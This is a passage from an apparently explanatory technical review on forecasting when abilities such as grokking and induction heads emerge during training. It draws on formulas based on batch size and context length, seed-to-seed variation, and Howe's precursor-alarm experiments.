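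Even the strictest rule has a false-alarm rate of 25%, far above the 5% cap that Howe uses. The signal still ranks the runs well, because a run that grokked scores higher than one that didn't in about 93% of such pairs. But on another group of seeds, the main rule gave almost no alarms and missed every grokking run, so the right threshold seems to vary even between seeds.

The alarm is also not a good predictor of when a network will grok. The 95% confidence interval for its median lead time runs from 142 to 2,426 steps, while grokking times at the standard weight decay varied by only about 360 steps around an average of 3,400.

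Training stopped at step 6,000, so some of the networks counted as false alarms might have grokked later. Wang and colleagues found that some networks without weight decay generalised only after step 500,000. Longer runs could lower the false-alarm rate, but an alarm that comes hundreds of thousands of steps early would be little use for predicting when a network will grok.

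## What determines when induction heads form?

Grokking has been studied mostly in small networks on artificial tasks, but induction heads form in nearly every language model trained on ordinary text. They form early in training, so researchers can repeat that part of a run under many settings with little compute. The best forecast so far uses a formula whose only inputs are the batch size and the context length, both of which developers choose before training.

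### Two heads in sequence

In the sequence A B C A, a previous-token head in a lower layer marks B as preceded by A, so an induction head at the second A can find B and make it more likely as the next token. To find B, the induction head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position. This works only if the keys contain the previous-token head's marks.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models gain from context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. At 0.4, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads and the bump in the loss appeared in the same period. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at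 completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether the heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $j$ is the position, and training sets the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$ separately for each head. The key for B now contains information about A, so one layer is enough to form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models showed it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, whereas this experiment intervened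 on how the heads form. The evidence is weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints per run. Some broader change, such as learning to combine layers, could also have produced both the heads and part of the improvement.

### Parts that are useful only together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why the change is so abrupt. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled pictures followed by a third picture to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them didn't help. The network first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there until an induction circuit formed, then rose to almost 100%.

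Singh and colleagues then trained networks while fixing the outputs of some parts of the circuit, so that those parts worked from the start. They call this *clamping*. When they clamped the whole previous-token step, the loss still fell abruptly, over about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly when the network only had to learn to copy the label to the output, and fairly smoothly when it only had to learn to match queries to keys. They conclude that three parts interact: noting the previous token, matching and copying.

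Their explanation uses a toy model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. If each is a single number and the target is 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, and the push on $a$ is

$$bc(1-abc).$$

When all three numbers are 0.1, this push is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. The two-layer linear networks of Saxe and colleagues plateau for the same reason, but with a product of only two weights.

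Different features of the data also affect different parts of the circuit. Adding picture classes slowed only the matching, and adding labels slowed only the copying. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Each part is much quicker to learn alone, so short runs with clamping could show whether a change in the data will cause a delay, but not how long the delay would be in a full run.

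Induction in language models similarly depends on several parts. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the first Pythia checkpoint that could continue a repeated sequence and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the previous checkpoint. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability, and both a previous-token head and a copying head were necessary.

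### A formula with two settings

Researchers have reported induction heads forming anywhere from 64 million tokens to several billion, so a fixed token count is a poor forecast. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that much of this variation depends on the batch size $B$ (the number of text sequences per step) and the context length $C$ (the number of tokens in each). The number of steps before the heads begin to form is

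$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}}.$$

Each step uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens is

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of training steps before induction heads form by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the steps by 35% but raises the tokens by 30%.

To find when induction heads began to form, Aoyama and colleagues gave each model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. They measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the copy to the token that came after its first occurrence. They plotted the best head's score over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the first bend as the onset. They did this for 29 GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens of web text, and for six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion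 parameters.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Each count is the number of steps multiplied by the number of tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so the counts would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the number of steps badly. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to 28 models at a time and used it to predict the number of steps for the other seven. It explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps.

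They repeated six of the settings with three random seeds each, and the seed made little difference. The table compares the typical observed onsets with the formula's predictions, which use the unrounded coefficients.

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted onset (step) | Observed onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
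| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The formula's average error is about 18% on settings that were also used to fit it. The effects of context length and batch size both seem to weaken at high values. Increasing context length from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the number of steps by 11%, while the formula gives 35%. Increasing batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16%, while the formula gives 40%.

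Very long contexts may delay induction heads. Zucchet and colleagues found that longer sequences lengthened the plateau in their recall task, which seems to contradict the formula. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context provides more tokens per step and more repetition, but also makes the right token harder to find. They suspect that this difficulty starts to outweigh the two benefits once those level off. Induction heads did form later in some of their long-context runs, but they don't know whether this is systematic.

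### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the formula and found no significant effect. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. Within that interval, the number of steps could change by a factor of almost two in either direction between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. All the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from Pythia models trained with the same batch size and context length.

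Baherwani and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that larger models learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned it. This result may be compatible with Aoyama and colleagues' finding because the two studies date different events. Aoyama and colleagues date when a head starts to attend to the right token, while Baherwani and colleagues require the model to rank the right answer first. A small model's heads could start forming as early as a larger model's but take longer to become strong enough to make the right answer rank first. Singh and colleagues also found that a network with only one head in its second layer learned the task later than one with eight, so extra heads may speed up learning.

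### The forecast for Pythia

Pythia uses a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, so

$$N = e^{13.26}\times 1{,}024^{0.63}\times 2{,}048^{0.38} \approx 0.82\text{ billion tokens}.$$

With unrounded coefficients, the formula gives 0.86 billion tokens, or about step 410. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured the ratio of each head's attention on the correct token to its attention on other positions in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. At 1.07 billion tokens (step 512), the ratio was 3.9 for the head that later became the strongest, far below Xu's threshold of 50. By 2.1 billion tokens (step 1,000), it was 125 for the strongest head at that point. The ability therefore appeared between these checkpoints, so the formula's date is 20% to 60% too early.

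Part of the gap comes from how onset is defined. A ratio of 3.9 is low, but it is above the roughly 1 seen in the earliest checkpoints, so the head had probably started to form. The formula may correctly date the first bend but still be too early to predict when the model can use the ability. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs. For Pythia, that version gives 0.95 billion tokens, not much later. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, however, it gives about 150 million tokens, compared with 48 million for the attention score.

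The formula may also be less accurate at Pythia's settings. None of the GPT-2 models combined a large batch with a long context, and the table suggests that further increases reduce the number of steps by less than the formula predicts. If Pythia needed about 810 steps, like the runs with a batch size of 512, its induction heads would begin to form at about 1.7 billion tokens.

The way a model represents position could also contribute. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, trained small models on a task that requires induction. Those with learned position vectors, as in GPT-2, formed the circuit after 600 steps, while those with rotary encoding, which Pythia uses, took 940. The formula includes neither the position encoding nor the learning rate, which was the same in all the GPT-2 runs.

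More frequent checkpoints would settle some of this. The public checkpoints near the transition are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, which date it only to within a factor of about two. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the same problem and solves it by retraining the smallest Pythia model and saving it every 100 steps. In the public checkpoints, Li found that the previous-token score rose from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000 in both the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models. Induction followed in the same window of 1 to 4 billion tokens, so the previous-token head might give a short warning.

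### How often word pairs repeat

Induction heads are useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog", the second "the" is the only repeat among five tokens, so the frequency is 0.2. The reliability is 0 because "dog" follows it instead of "cat".

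They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different values of each. Heads failed to form when either was too low, and the boundary was roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 0.2 when the frequency is 0.5, and about 0.9 when the frequency is 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

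Repetition isn't enough for induction heads to form if each word is otherwise independent of the one before. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on such text and, using the attention score, found no induction heads even when both values were 0.9. Other measures did show some copying. Close to the boundary, heads formed only when the text also had word categories and a few very common words, as natural language does.

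The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token pieces of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the frequency is about 0.17 and the reliability only 0.07, well below the boundary. Yet models trained on that text with a context length of 64 do form induction heads. This may be because the artificial text spread repetition evenly across words, while real text concentrates it in names and set phrases. The averages would then understate how useful copying is for names and set phrases.

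Above the boundary, repetition seems to affect how quickly the heads strengthen more than when they start. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size changes only the onset of the rise, which they call *shifting*, while context length also changes its slope, which they call *slanting*. To isolate repetition, they kept both settings fixed and selected pieces of natural text so that a chosen share contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the rise steeper, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation with the onset was −0.64, which isn't statistically significant, but they tested so few settings that they could have missed a real shift. When only 30% of the pieces contained a repeated pair, no heads formed.

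The data could therefore affect when the ability becomes usable, even if it doesn't change the onset. The Pile, Pythia's training data, is much more repetitive than the web text. In 1,024-token pieces, its reliability is 0.54, compared with 0.14 for the web text. Aoyama and colleagues didn't train otherwise identical models on both, so we don't know how much this changes the timing.

### Other models with a billion parameters

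Most public models can't be used to test the formula because their first checkpoints come too late. OLMo 1B, another open language model, uses about 2 million tokens per step. The formula predicts that its induction heads start to form at roughly 0.7 to 1 billion tokens, depending on how each step divides into batch size and context length, but the earliest public checkpoint is at 2 billion. The earliest checkpoint for OLMoE, a related model, is at 20 billion. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 1B could already copy a repeated label at 21 billion tokens, the first checkpoint examined. These results are consistent with early formation, but they would be even if the formula were wrong by a factor of two or more.

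The date of formation also depends heavily on the criterion. Xu finds one of OLMo 1B's three final induction heads at 2 billion tokens and two of them at 10 billion, while a rule that requires any three strong heads puts formation at 23 billion. Early induction heads don't always last. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at the first checkpoint put more than 150 times as much attention on the correct token as on other positions, but by the end of training the ratio was 3 or less. A forecaster who followed only the final heads would therefore date the ability too late.

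Starting weights can also affect when induction heads form. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a model that started from weights already trained on English formed them earlier than a freshly initialised model, which formed its own between about 15 and 30 million words into training. Developers often start from existing weights, and the formula doesn't cover those runs.

Predicting when induction heads form is also different from predicting when a model can learn a task from a few examples. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training data of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve performance on tasks with a few worked examples. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a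 word. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most harm to the models trained only on natural text, so the heads added by the repeated sequences seem to have been largely redundant.

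## How much does timing vary between random seeds?

Runs that differ only in random seed gain a capability at different steps, which limits the accuracy of any forecast made from the settings alone. The formula for induction heads, for example, uses only the batch size and the context length, so it predicts the same step for every run that shares them. In most small networks that researchers have trained repeatedly, the standard deviation of the transition time is below about 20% of the mean. In language models, the seed can also determine whether a capability appears at all.

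### Small networks trained many times

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed. The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a 1.31-fold range. Guessing step 6,525 for every seed would have been off by at most 875 steps, so a forecast that tracks each seed has to beat that guess. In the settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the onset of induction heads had a standard deviation of roughly 2% to 16%.

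Grokking times vary by similar amounts. Kataria reran ten configurations with five seeds each and found a median standard deviation of 8% of the mean. The standard deviation rose to 18% near the boundary where networks stop grokking within the training budget. Kataria gives 18% as the maximum, but the results also include a configuration at 68%. Its networks grokked at about step 350 on average, so the standard deviation was only about 240 steps, though one of the five runs never grokked.

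The definition of the event can exaggerate the spread. Among the 29 transformers that Truong and colleagues trained with different seeds, the slowest took about twice as long as the fastest to reach 95% test accuracy, but about 20 times as long to reach 99%.

The order in which capabilities appear can vary less between seeds than the training steps at which they appear. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained six model sizes with three seeds each. The step at which a hard task appeared typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but easy tasks appeared before hard ones every time.

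### Ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes

For language models, the best evidence comes from ten Pythia training runs at each of five model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard benchmarks starts to improve at around step 1,000, whatever the size or seed. They also used weight statistics, such as the norm, to divide each run into five states. Models with 14 to 70 million parameters left the first state at about step 5,000 to 7,000, with a standard deviation of 600 to 700 steps. Even excluding two outlier runs, models with 410 million parameters left it at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps.

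Those two runs had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. The sequence of states identified them, but only when it covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much compute.

Baherwani and colleagues tested the same runs on specific abilities. In their copying task, a model reads a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and must supply that number. The ability counts as present if the right number is the model's most likely next token. If the final checkpoint gave the right answer, they used binary search to find the earliest checkpoint that did. They dated the ability's appearance halfway between that checkpoint and the one before it. Late checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so dates in that range could be wrong by up to 500 steps.

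All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy, but at widely different points in training. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned to. A harder task is completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" after a text introduces both people. Even at around 124 million parameters, models trained from most seeds often can't do this.

A run that gives a wrong answer at the end counts as never having learned, so some of the failed runs may have learned to copy and then lost the ability. Baherwani and colleagues report that abilities didn't disappear once they emerged. But Howe found that the strongest induction score in the 70-million-parameter Pythia fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, and van der Wal and colleagues saw benchmark accuracy drop midway through training at every size below 410 million parameters.

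Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the last unsuccessful one, which gave it most of the ability. The rest of the mechanism must therefore have been largely in place already. This only shows what the model lacked shortly before it succeeded, but a separate experiment suggests that attention also accounts for the long wait. The researchers trained small transformers to predict rows of cells in which each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. With 512 cells per row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps.

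### Do larger models learn earlier?

Larger models learn to copy earlier on average, even though model size doesn't seem to affect when induction heads form. This could be because smaller models take longer to turn new heads into correct answers. Howe's measurements of the average improvement in predicting repeated tokens, which rises as soon as the heads begin to help, fit this explanation. The improvement jumped at the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

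Ranking the right token first is harder. All ten 410-million-parameter models passed the main copying test, but Baherwani and colleagues found that only seven could copy every string in a larger set. They also trained new 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, about five times as long as Pythia takes to form induction heads. These models learned to complete a repeated word, but none passed the copying test, perhaps partly because their training text was different.

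This explanation may not be complete. Aoyama and colleagues also measured when accuracy began to rise, and again found no significant effect of model size. However, their confidence interval is consistent with a model with 410 million parameters starting to improve up to 1.9 times sooner than one with 14 million. This comparison is also an extrapolation, because their smallest model had 50 million parameters.

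### Two clusters of outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the accuracies formed a low cluster and a high cluster. The high cluster appeared suddenly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Above that size, the share of successful runs grew gradually.

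A scaling curve usually shows one run per model size, so it can jump when runs at neighboring sizes happen to fall in different clusters. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues picked two curves as the extremes, an abrupt jump from seed 93 and an almost straight line from seed 205. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

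Suppose a run has a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of success at three increasing model sizes. With one run per size, the jump will appear at the middle size 32% of the time and at the largest size 32% of the time. In 20% of cases, a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained parts of existing language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, using 80 different seeds, then trained the models on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at 25% (chance level) or above. The group near 0% hadn't learned to answer in the required format. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around chance or better.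 The smaller models also formed clusters when scored by their loss on the exam questions, but the distribution of their overall training loss had a single smooth peak, so researchers could not have used it to tell which runs had failed.

Changing the random seed normally changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between 1.3-billion-parameter models even when all were trained on the data in the same order.

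If runs form two clusters at the end of training, one may contain runs that have already transitioned and the other runs that would do so later. Other runs may never transition, because they have settled on a different solution. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, which requires moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. After 600,000 steps, most six-layer networks followed this rule, but some consistently followed a simpler rule based on word order. For an ability like this, a forecaster needs to give the probability that it will appear as well as a date.

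### Growth from a random start or a jump over a barrier

How much the timing varies depends on how networks leave the plateau. In an escape from a saddle point, some quantity $x$ grows exponentially at a rate $\omega$. Suppose its starting value is $\sigma z$, where $z$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian (bell curve), and the transition comes when its size reaches $10{,}000\,\sigma$. The event time is then

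$$t = \frac{\ln 10{,}000 - \ln|z|}{\omega} = \frac{9.21 - \ln|z|}{\omega}.$$

The term $-\ln|z|$ has a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 1.11. The average time is therefore $9.85/\omega$ and the standard deviation $1.11/\omega$, or 11% of the average. The spread is small because a run that starts ten times closer to zero takes only $2.3/\omega$ longer. If the threshold were 100 million times $\sigma$, the average time would almost double but the standard deviation would stay the same, so it would fall to 6% of the average.

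A network could instead be stuck behind a barrier until random noise in training pushes it over. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time equals its mean. The table compares the two cases for an average wait of 10,000 steps.

| | Exponential growth | Memoryless jump |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1,100 steps | 10,000 steps |
| Middle 90% of runs | Steps 8,700–12,200 | Steps 500–30,000 |
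| Fastest 1% of runs | Before step 8,400 | Before step 100 |
| Average further wait if nothing has happened by step 10,000 | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |

Researchers have proposed both kinds of explanation for grokking. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) derives a distribution of grokking times in a solvable model whose only randomness is in its Gaussian starting weights. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes the plateau as a saddle that networks need weight decay to leave. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that networks must cross barriers to leave the plateau, and predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate.

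The barrier explanation doesn't fit the modular arithmetic experiments well. Kataria trained on all the examples at every step, which removes the noise from random batches, and most of the networks still grokked. The time they took to grok also varied far less between seeds than it would if grokking were a memoryless jump.

### What repeated runs can show

About ten runs are usually enough to tell whether timing varies by 11% or by 100% between seeds. A lack of very early successes is also evidence that the jumps aren't memoryless. In Howe's experiment, none of the 30 networks learned induction before step 5,650. If each network had the same chance of learning it at every step, however long it had already trained, the probability of this would be less than one in a billion, even with an average wait of 7,400 steps.

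*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) applied similar tests to networks learning parity tasks. No run succeeded early, whereas networks searching at random would have been most likely to succeed in the earliest steps. When the researchers trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random examples, the learning times were close together, so most of the variation came from the starting weights.

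A large spread doesn't prove there is a barrier. When the loss around the starting point is flatter than at a typical saddle, the timing depends much more on the starting value. For an information exponent of 3, the noise-free version of Ben Arous and colleagues' equation makes the wait proportional to $1/|z|$, which gives a 31-fold range for the middle 90% of runs. A small spread doesn't rule out a barrier either, because a network could have a long, regular build-up before a short random wait.

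Researchers could help separate these cases by copying a network partway through its plateau and training each copy with a different data order. If the transition depends on growth already under way, the copies should transition at similar times. If it depends on a memoryless jump, their remaining waits should vary as much as those of fresh runs.

Fitting one curve to runs with many different settings is a weaker test. Kataria fitted a Weibull distribution and got a shape parameter of 1.4. A value of 1 means the chance of a transition stays constant over time, and a higher value means it rises. A value of 1.4 also implies a standard deviation of about 70% of the mean. Since changing the seed typically changed the time by only 8%, most of this spread must come from differences between settings that the fit doesn't capture.

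If the wait is mostly exponential growth, a forecast from the settings could come within about 10% of the event time, and measuring the growing quantity early in a run could improve on that. If the wait ends in a memoryless jump, the settings can still predict its average length, but no measurement during the plateau can help predict when a particular run will jump. A forecaster can then give only probabilities, such as a 63% chance of a transition by step 10,000 when the average wait is 10,000 steps.

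## Has a transition been forecast within a single run?

To predict whether a particular run will gain an ability early or late, a forecaster has to measure something during that run. Howe ran the most complete test of this so far, using small transformers that learn induction. The forecasts came about 1,000 steps before the ability appeared, and nearly all were within 150 steps of when it did, even for runs Howe trained after settling on the forecasting rule. The rule failed in later experiments that changed the language and the training settings, which led to two repairs.

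### Thirty runs and fifteen controls

The main experiment used the 30 two-layer transformers that learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. They trained on an artificial language in which each token sets the probabilities for the next and passages repeat at varying distances. If the distance never varied, a network could predict the repeat by looking a fixed number of tokens back, without an induction head. Howe's first design allowed this shortcut, and a trial run exposed it.

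Howe measured the ability by the *copy advantage*, which is how much better the network predicts tokens when they repeat. The event is the first time this advantage reaches 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, so an advantage of 2 nats means giving the right token about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm is based on the previous-token head that induction heads rely on. At each evaluation, Howe scored how strongly each first-layer head attended to the previous token, and the alarm went off when the highest score reached 0.10.

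To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 *blocked runs*, which could not learn induction. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so copying did not improve predictions. Five used one-layer networks, which can't form the two-step circuit. Howe published the rules, the predictions and the conditions for failure before training the networks, though in Howe's own repository and not with a third party.

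### The previous-token head and the training loss

In all 30 runs, the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the event. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the steps the network took to learn induction.

| Signal | Rank correlation with event time | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 |
| Early improvement in copying | −0.03 | – |

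The loss rule ranked the runs as well as the precursor did, even though it was a nowcast. In at least one run, its alarm came 25 steps after the event. It also had an unfair advantage, because Howe chose the threshold that worked best on these runs. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, and on that measure the precursor did not beat the loss rule. Howe reports this as a failed prediction and now requires both lead time and correlation.

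The blocked runs produced no false alarms. Without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061. Howe had expected the head to form anyway and set off the alarm. But in this language, attending to the previous token helps predict the next one only when passages repeat, because otherwise the current token provides all the information needed.

Howe then forecast that the event would occur 975 steps after each alarm, and used the errors on the first 15 seeds to set the width of a 90% interval. Under the usual rule, which *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) sets out, the margin for $m$ calibration runs is the $\lceil 0.9(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest error. With 15 runs, that is the 15th smallest, which is the largest error. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 of the other runs.

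A perfect score is not very surprising here. If the 30 runs are interchangeable, the largest error has an even chance of falling among the calibration runs, and in that case the intervals cover all the remaining runs. The intervals' narrow width is better evidence, because a forecaster who ignored the alarm would have needed an interval 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 events.

The alarm also comes about 85% of the way to the transition, which makes the forecast easier because most of the difference between fast and slow seeds has already appeared by then. The experiment doesn't explain why the previous-token head forms earlier in some runs than in others.

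### Two blind tests

For the blind tests, Howe kept the same alarm and predicted that the event would occur 825 to 1,125 steps after it. Howe set the pass mark at seven correct intervals out of ten.

In the first test, the networks were a quarter wider and the density of repetition fell from 0.75 to 0.6, and all ten events fell inside their intervals. In the second, Howe replaced the language with another of the same kind, in which different tokens tend to follow one another, and nine of the ten events fell inside. The median lead was about 1,000 steps in both tests. Each test also included three blocked runs, and none set off the alarm.

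Neither test changed how fast the networks learned by very much, however, which turned out to be important.

### When the precursor is useful by itself

The original language made false alarms unlikely, since a previous-token head was useful there only for copying. Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token helps determine the next one even when nothing repeats, so that the head was useful whether or not a network could learn induction.

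Howe correctly predicted that the alarm would fail. It went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, although none of them gained the ability.

Howe's fix was a combined alarm, specified before the experiment. It goes off only when the previous-token score and the early improvement in copying both pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. The copying signal is not reliable alone either, and gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined alarm gave none in the ten blocked runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten runs where the model could learn induction, the alarms came in exactly the same order across runs as the events they predicted, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

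It isn't clear why the timing was so good. In this language the previous-token head can form early for reasons unrelated to induction, so the copying signal probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. Yet in the original language, early improvement in copying had no relation to the event time. Howe had to discard two earlier designs for the new language. One was too hard for the networks to learn, so training gave no pressure to form the head, and the other was so rich that induction didn't appear before training ended.

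Over the whole study, the combined alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. These are too few runs to establish that its false-alarm rate is below Howe's cap of 5%, because a rule with a true rate of almost 9% would still produce no false alarms in 33 runs about 5% of the time.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

Next, Howe changed the learning rate and the batch size to see what determines the gap between alarm and event. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. With either change, a gap of 975 steps would grow to roughly 2,200 or 2,300, so the fixed 975-step rule would predict the event more than 1,200 steps too early.

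The gap was much steadier as a share of the total wait. Across 80 runs, including the trap language with its combined alarm, the median alarm came 84.3% of the way to the event. The individual figures ranged from 73.9% to 89.8%. Dividing by 0.843 gives the new rule:

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

We would expect this if a lower learning rate mainly slows the whole process, lengthening the waits before and after the alarm by similar factors. The two rules are hard to tell apart within the original 30 runs, because a gap of 15.7% comes to about 890 steps for the fastest network and 1,160 for the slowest, which is close to the observed range.

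This example compares the forecasts for two invented alarms, one at the original settings and one at half the learning rate. The proportional intervals use Howe's range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step.

| | Original settings | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5,500 | 12,000 |
| Fixed rule | 6,475 (6,325–6,625) | 12,975 (12,825–13,125) |
| Proportional rule | 6,545 (6,105–7,480) | 14,280 (13,320–16,320) |

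If the gap in the second run is 2.27 times 975 steps, the event comes at about step 14,210. The proportional rule is then off by 70 steps, and the fixed rule by more than 1,200.

The proportional rule gives a much wider interval. In the first run it covers 1,375 steps, hardly better than the 1,750-step range available without an alarm. The fixed rule is therefore far more useful at familiar settings. The proportional rule is valuable when the settings are new and nobody yet knows how long the networks will take.

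Because Howe found the proportion by looking back at finished runs, it had to be tested blind on new ones. Five new networks were trained at a learning rate not used in the earlier runs, and all five events fell within the interval. That alone would be weak evidence, because the interval was wide enough to include nearly all the events in the previous 80 runs. But the five events came at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step, so the single prediction of 1.19 would have been within about 3% every time.

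Howe can't yet explain the 84% figure. One hypothesis is that different patterns in the data compete for the network's gradient updates, which would delay the precursor and the ability together. The proportion might differ for other architectures or abilities.

### Grokking under changed training recipes

Before the induction experiments, Howe tried similar forecasts on 466 grokking runs. Some were transformers learning modular arithmetic, and others were simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. Many had unusual training recipes, which together shifted the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

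*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) describes the arithmetic recipes. One adds a second loss that pulls together the network's internal signals for examples in the same group. When the groups matched the correct answers to $a+b$, 22 of 30 networks generalised within 50,000 steps. When they matched $a-b$, 14 of 15 did, probably because both operations use the same periodic features. With random groups, none of 20 did. Another holds the weight norm low, which made networks generalise a median of 8.6 times sooner. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), combining the two on modular multiplication cut the median time to generalise from 19,700 steps to 2,250.

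On the digit task, forecasts worked well as long as the training recipe stayed the same. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the grokking delay, on held-out seeds. It never predicted a transition on runs that had learned the wrong structure. On fresh runs its lead was 18,000 steps, well above the 5,200-step target Howe had set beforehand.

Howe then calibrated the forecasters on ordinary runs only and applied them to runs with altered recipes. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero. This fits Truong and colleagues' finding that networks grokked at whatever level the norm was clamped, which makes a threshold learned from ordinary runs of little use for predicting when a clamped network will generalise. The added loss changes the relation between norm and generalisation in a different way. In the arithmetic experiments it raised the norm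 from about 50 to between 105 and 150, and many of those networks still generalised, whereas all 15 ordinary networks that Howe forced through the same norms failed to generalise.

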